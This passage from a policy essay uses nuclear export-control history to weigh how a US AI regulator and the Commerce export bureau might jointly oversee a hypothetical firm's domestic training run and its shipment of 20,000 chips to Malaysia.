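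In June 2010 the White House said the proposed licensing agency would be independent, with a board of cabinet members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020). The agency would probably have taken over licensing from Commerce, State and Treasury. The NRC and the Energy Department would have kept their nuclear licences, because they handled relatively few applications from a small group of exporters.

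Only Congress could create the agency. At a hearing in May 2011, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, doubted the need for a "costly and perhaps unaccountable new federal bureaucracy" (Liang, *House Takes Up Export Reform Debate*, 2011). The administration reportedly drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it in 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative*, 2014). The administration did carry out smaller parts of the plan, such as a combined list of restricted buyers.

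Gates himself gave the main argument against his proposal, which is that in theory the departments can check one another because Defense represents security, Commerce trade and State diplomacy. He thought that in practice this mostly caused confusion. But much of the confusion he described came from separate lists and overlapping jurisdiction, and agencies can share a list while still judging applications separately. A board of cabinet members would have had the same disagreements, probably in private.

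An independent regulator can also say things that a department defending a policy will not, as the NRC did over the fuel for India. This matters for chips because Commerce both promotes and restricts American exports. The Reagan administration moved export licensing out of Commerce's trade agency in 1985 to separate it from promotion, but the same Secretary still runs both.

The nuclear record therefore favours having a separate safety regulator and keeping export licensing for chips in one agency. Fernhill would deal with the regulator about the Ohio training run and with BIS about the shipment. A single agency would see the whole transaction, but two agencies could get much of that advantage by sharing files. When the White House proposed the merger, it complained that no agency knew how many export licences the government had granted in total. By 2016, a shared computer system had begun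 to solve that problem without a merger.

### Object, activity or end use

Congress would next have to decide what gives each agency authority over a case. That authority could depend on the object (the chip), the activity (training a model or renting out computing power) or the end use (what the buyer wants it for).

Nuclear exporters have had less trouble with lists of controlled objects than with the Energy Department's loosely worded rule on "assistance". End-use tests, such as the one for deuterium, depend heavily on what the buyer says about the intended use.

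Glasgow and colleagues give an example of how a loose definition can widen controls. Under the guidelines that nuclear suppliers share, controls on technology for a reactor coolant pump cover the information needed to develop, produce or use the pump. Before the 2015 rule, Energy controlled technical information merely related to the pump, as well as economic analyses of nuclear technology and help with procurement. The scope of a law requiring permission for "assistance with AI training" could easily expand in the same way, so naming the particular acts that need permission would be safer.

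An object test suits Fernhill's shipment, because BIS can count chips and measure their speed. It suits the Ohio run less well, since owning 100,000 chips is not dangerous in itself. For that run, the regulator could count the operations used in training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer this measure because a regulator can apply it before training, when nobody can test the model yet. They accept that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold out of date, and suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less computing power than earlier models needed.

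Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the developer as a whole, including its research practices and internal use of models, rather than individual models. Developers already change their models almost every week, and many older thresholds would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Regulating the developer would work well for Fernhill at home, where one regulator could supervise the company without deciding whether each update was a new model, but BIS would still need a unit it could count at the border.

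These tests are harder to apply to the engineers, because the risk depends partly on who they are, and even the existing agencies disagree about how to determine a person's nationality. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2010 GAO audit found that Commerce used a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Commerce could treat a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Malaysia as Malaysian, while Energy would still treat her as Chinese. Japan has used a third test, which counts Japanese citizens as non-residents if they have lived abroad for more than two years.

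If an AI regulator chose its own definition of nationality, it and BIS could give Fernhill opposite answers about the same engineer. Congress could avoid this by having BIS decide who may log in from abroad, having the regulator decide what those users may run on the Ohio chips, and requiring both to use BIS's definition.

### Accepting another agency's finding

Suppose the regulator concludes that the Ohio data centre is secure and that Fernhill may train its model. Congress could require BIS to accept this finding when it considers the Malaysian shipment, allow BIS to use it as evidence, or require BIS to start again.

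One agency needs the final word on each question of classification. Gates described an exporter who knowingly shipped without a licence a carbon composite used in the nose cones of long-range missiles. The exporter escaped prosecution by producing conflicting rulings from two agencies about whether the material needed a licence. BIS should therefore decide whether a chip is over the export threshold, and the regulator whether a training run is over the domestic one.

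Judgments about risk are different, because one agency may not have considered the risk that worries the other, as with the NRC's plant clearances for foreign engineers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the research organisation RAND's scale of five security levels for AI developers. He wrote in September 2024 that no company met the third level, which should be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If the regulator certified the Ohio site at that level, BIS could rely on the certificate for that site, but it would still have to find out who guarded the chips in Malaysia.

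The case for making BIS accept a negative finding is stronger. Belfield suggests that governments could let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with domestic rules. Without that condition, Fernhill could respond to a refusal in Ohio by moving the training to Malaysia.

This would give the regulator a power over BIS much like the one the executive branch has over the NRC's export licences. Congress would need to limit that power to the regulator's own subject. The regulator could then block the shipment because Fernhill had broken a safety rule, but not because it disliked American policy on Malaysia. Russia set a similar limit for its most sensitive nuclear exports, allowing the ministries that reviewed an application to comment only on matters within their jurisdiction.

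### Settling disputes in public

The agencies could still disagree about a shipment that broke no rule. For example, the regulator might think Fernhill could not shut down the Malaysian data centre in an emergency, while BIS might want to approve the chips before a Chinese supplier wins the business.

Under the 1995 order on Commerce's licences, the regulator would have no vote in this dispute. Congress could add it to the departments that vote, but a regulator with one vote among five could lose without anyone outside the government knowing. The dispute over fuel for India is a better model in this respect, because both sides had to explain themselves in public after the NRC refused.

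For chips, the law could send a disputed licence to the President with a written opinion from each side, and require the government to publish both opinions with secrets removed. It should also set a deadline for Commerce to carry out the President's decision. Otherwise a President might decide the same question several times without result, as Trump reportedly did with Megaspeed.

The rules for arms sales also offer a way to inform Congress. The government must notify Congress 30 days before it licenses a commercial export of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more. The notice period is 15 days for exports to NATO members and a few other allies, and the dollar thresholds are higher for some allies. This is a weak check, because Congress can stop the sale only by passing a law. But if the same rule applied to large shipments of chips, members would at least learn about Fernhill's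 from the government rather than from the press, which is how they learned about several of the Saudi nuclear approvals.

Public hearings on individual shipments are harder to justify. Glasgow and colleagues found no comparable right to intervene in the four foreign systems, and they blamed petitions from opponents for long delays at the NRC in the 1970s and 1980s. Their example, the Philippine reactor, is a poor one, because most of that delay came from the State Department's request to wait. They also call such interventions "very rare". A better objection is that a hearing on chips could expose sensitive information, such as the size and layout of Fernhill's data centres, to a company's rivals. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of regulating computing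 power.

### Deadlines

Part 810 is a warning about delay. GAO's median times for the three stages of the Part 810 process add up to 301 days, though that sum is not the median for the whole process. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reports that the average approval took 130 days in the 1990s and later rose to almost 400.

AI systems can change a great deal in 301 days. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would produce about tenfold growth in 301 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a stricter version of the measure and gave a doubling time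 of about 4.2 months, which would produce roughly fivefold growth.

Neither figure measures danger, and the trend may not continue. The comparison also matters more for some decisions than others. Fernhill's chips will lose value during 301 days in a warehouse, but they won't become more powerful. A safety review of its model could be obsolete by then, because Fernhill might already have a better model.

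An agency can decide quickly without a legal deadline. In fiscal year 2000, Commerce took an average of 50 days to review an export licence application, and State took 46, according to GAO. State also handled four times as many applications as Commerce. Commerce had to meet the time limits in the 1995 order, but State had no general deadline until 2008, when President George W. Bush told it to finish most reviews within 60 days. Critics did complain about State's delays and backlogs, which an average can hide.

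The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Commerce treats another agency's silence as consent, while Energy has waited for every reply. For a shipment as large as Fernhill's, an application still unanswered at the deadline could go automatically to a senior official with a few days to decide. A slow agency then couldn't block the export indefinitely or approve it by failing to reply.

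The training run can follow a different timetable. Belfield points out that only a few companies can train the largest models, and that they do so once or twice a year and plan each run well in advance. The regulator could therefore review Fernhill's plans while the company prepares. Minor updates could go ahead under standing permission, with reports afterwards, much like a general authorization under Part 810.

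### Monitoring and penalties

Somebody also has to check what happens to the chips after they reach Malaysia. As of 2020, BIS's enforcement arm had ten offices outside Washington and officers in seven foreign countries. It also relied on the Department of Homeland Security for investigations overseas.

BIS can impose heavy penalties for violations. Under the 2018 export law, the maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. If Fernhill's chips cost $30,000 each (another invented figure), the shipment would be worth $600 million and the maximum penalty would be $1.2 billion. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison. An AI regulator should have clear power to impose fines from the start, since Energy was unsure for years whether it could fine anyone under Part 810.

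Finding violations is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip export controls assume the government can check how buyers use chips, notice diversion through other countries and stop restricted customers from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud. He found that the controls provided none of these abilities. He wrote in April, before BIS's rule on renting. That rule makes exporters ask more questions, but BIS still needs a way to check the answers.

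Ansari rated 20 technical methods by how ready they were. Several could help with Fernhill:

- Billing and hardware records already show who is using how many chips, at least within one cloud company.
- Software can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing.
- Electricity use can reveal a large data centre but cannot show by itself whether the chips are training AI or modelling the climate.
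- Meters built into chips could count operations directly. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

For now, then, the agencies would depend mostly on company records. Fernhill could divide a training run between Ohio and Malaysia so that neither part crossed the regulator's threshold. If the regulator saw only the Ohio records and BIS saw only the Malaysian ones, both might miss the run, just as the nuclear agencies could miss small sales of deuterium.

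One of the two agencies should therefore keep a combined record of the large data centres that American companies run at home and abroad, and both should be able to use it. The agencies would also need enough staff to read it, since NNSA closely examined few of the reports it received from exporters.

Belfield describes a way to check the records without seeing Fernhill's work. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responded late might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use.

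### Are AI chips like uranium?

All this assumes that the nuclear record is a fair guide to chips. Sastry and colleagues make the most careful case for the comparison. They compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Enriching uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material requires expensive equipment that governments can monitor, and training a powerful AI model requires expensive chips that governments may also be able to monitor.

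Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies can make them. Each dual-use item on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Proposals for international limits on chips by Belfield and by Al Ramiah and colleagues also rely on this concentration. Ansari warns that it may not last. The most useful technical controls would take years to develop, and by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips without American help.

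The comparison is weaker on volume. The Department of Energy approved 89 specific authorizations for nuclear technology in six years. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single data centre for the largest models could hold the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips. An agency can examine a reactor sale in detail, but it would have to handle most chip shipments by category.

Uranium also keeps its strategic value much longer than a chip does. Fuel enriched to 5 percent is no closer to weapons grade after a year in storage. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient each year. If so, a training run that would take the Malaysian chips 96 days now would take about three weeks next year. A fixed limit on training operations would therefore allow increasingly capable models, even on the same chips.

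Remote access weakens the comparison further. Fernhill's engineers in Malaysia can use the chips in Ohio over the internet, whereas a country can't enrich uranium remotely in somebody else's centrifuges. Sharing nuclear know-how is a closer parallel to remote access, and the rules on it have caused exporters more confusion and delay than any other part of the American system.

Copying is a more serious problem. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a country with stolen bomb designs still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone with stolen model weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and needs much less computing power to run the model. If one of Fernhill's engineers copied the weights, taking back all 20,000 chips would not undo the damage.

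They conclude that governments should act before powerful weights are widely available. This is a good but partial reply, and it supports guarding the weights as well as the chips. To guard both, the regulator would have to be strict about security in Ohio, and BIS would need to be able to control the export of weights again.

Sastry and colleagues mention other limits. Inspectors can trace nuclear material by its radiation, but chips emit nothing distinctive. An advanced model also has many more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to guess. Nuclear controls developed over decades, often in response to crises, and they didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues still consider the nuclear system a "proof of concept" for controlling a valuable dual-use technology worldwide, citing the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence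 of nuclear terrorism. The controls probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the cost and difficulty of building a bomb.

### No treaty behind the shipment

If Fernhill were selling a reactor to Malaysia, the United States and Malaysia would first need a 123 agreement, and Malaysia would have to accept full-scope safeguards. No comparable agreement or inspection system covers chip exports. BIS can set conditions for Fernhill and its subsidiary, but Malaysia has made no general promise to keep the chips from third countries or to allow inspections of its data centres.

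The lack of bilateral agreements may matter less than the lack of inspections. None of the four foreign suppliers in the 2012 study required a bilateral agreement before a nuclear export, though they had signed them with most of their important customers. All four belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines call for full-scope safeguards in the buyer's country, so they could rely on those inspections even without a separate agreement. Several American agreements took more than ten years to negotiate, and a shipment of chips would be obsolete by then.

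Belfield proposes something similar for AI. An international agency would check whether countries regulated their largest training runs properly, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would give governments a reason to accept inspections, as access to nuclear technology has. He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if larger models stopped improving, if algorithms improved enough to need far fewer chips, or if developers learned to train large models across many small sites.

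Inspectors would also need reliable tools. Ansari finds that the methods most useful for checking a treaty, such as meters in chips and mathematical proof of what a company trained, are the least developed. He thinks inspectors could manage with equipment that reveals tampering but cannot prevent it, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear material. This is more realistic than making a chip that nobody can modify, but a country would still have to let the inspectors in.

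### The case for looser oversight

Ball doubts that a central, nuclear-style regulator would suit AI, whatever happens with treaties. Software is easy to copy and changes quickly, and a traditional agency would probably adapt too slowly. Capabilities that only a few companies have today will soon be cheap enough for many others. He thinks governments cannot achieve complete control and should aim for "a modicum of order".

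He would instead let private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Several certifiers could compete, so the government could see which methods worked.

Sastry and colleagues accept much of Ball's point about the spread of capabilities. They suggest that controls on computing power may delay people from getting a dangerous capability rather than prevent it, and that society could use the delay to prepare. On this view, a regulator could be worthwhile even if its controls lasted only a few years. It would have to work much faster than the nuclear agencies usually have, or most of that time would pass before it made its first decisions.

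Ball's plan could replace part of the regulator's work in Ohio, where a private certifier might inspect Fernhill's security and testing more quickly than a new federal agency could. But Fernhill could decline to take part, and the companies that most needed inspection might be the ones that declined. The plan concerns the development of AI systems, so it would not replace BIS. A certifier could advise that the Malaysian data centre was unsafe, but the government would still have to decide whether to let the 20,000 chips leave the country.
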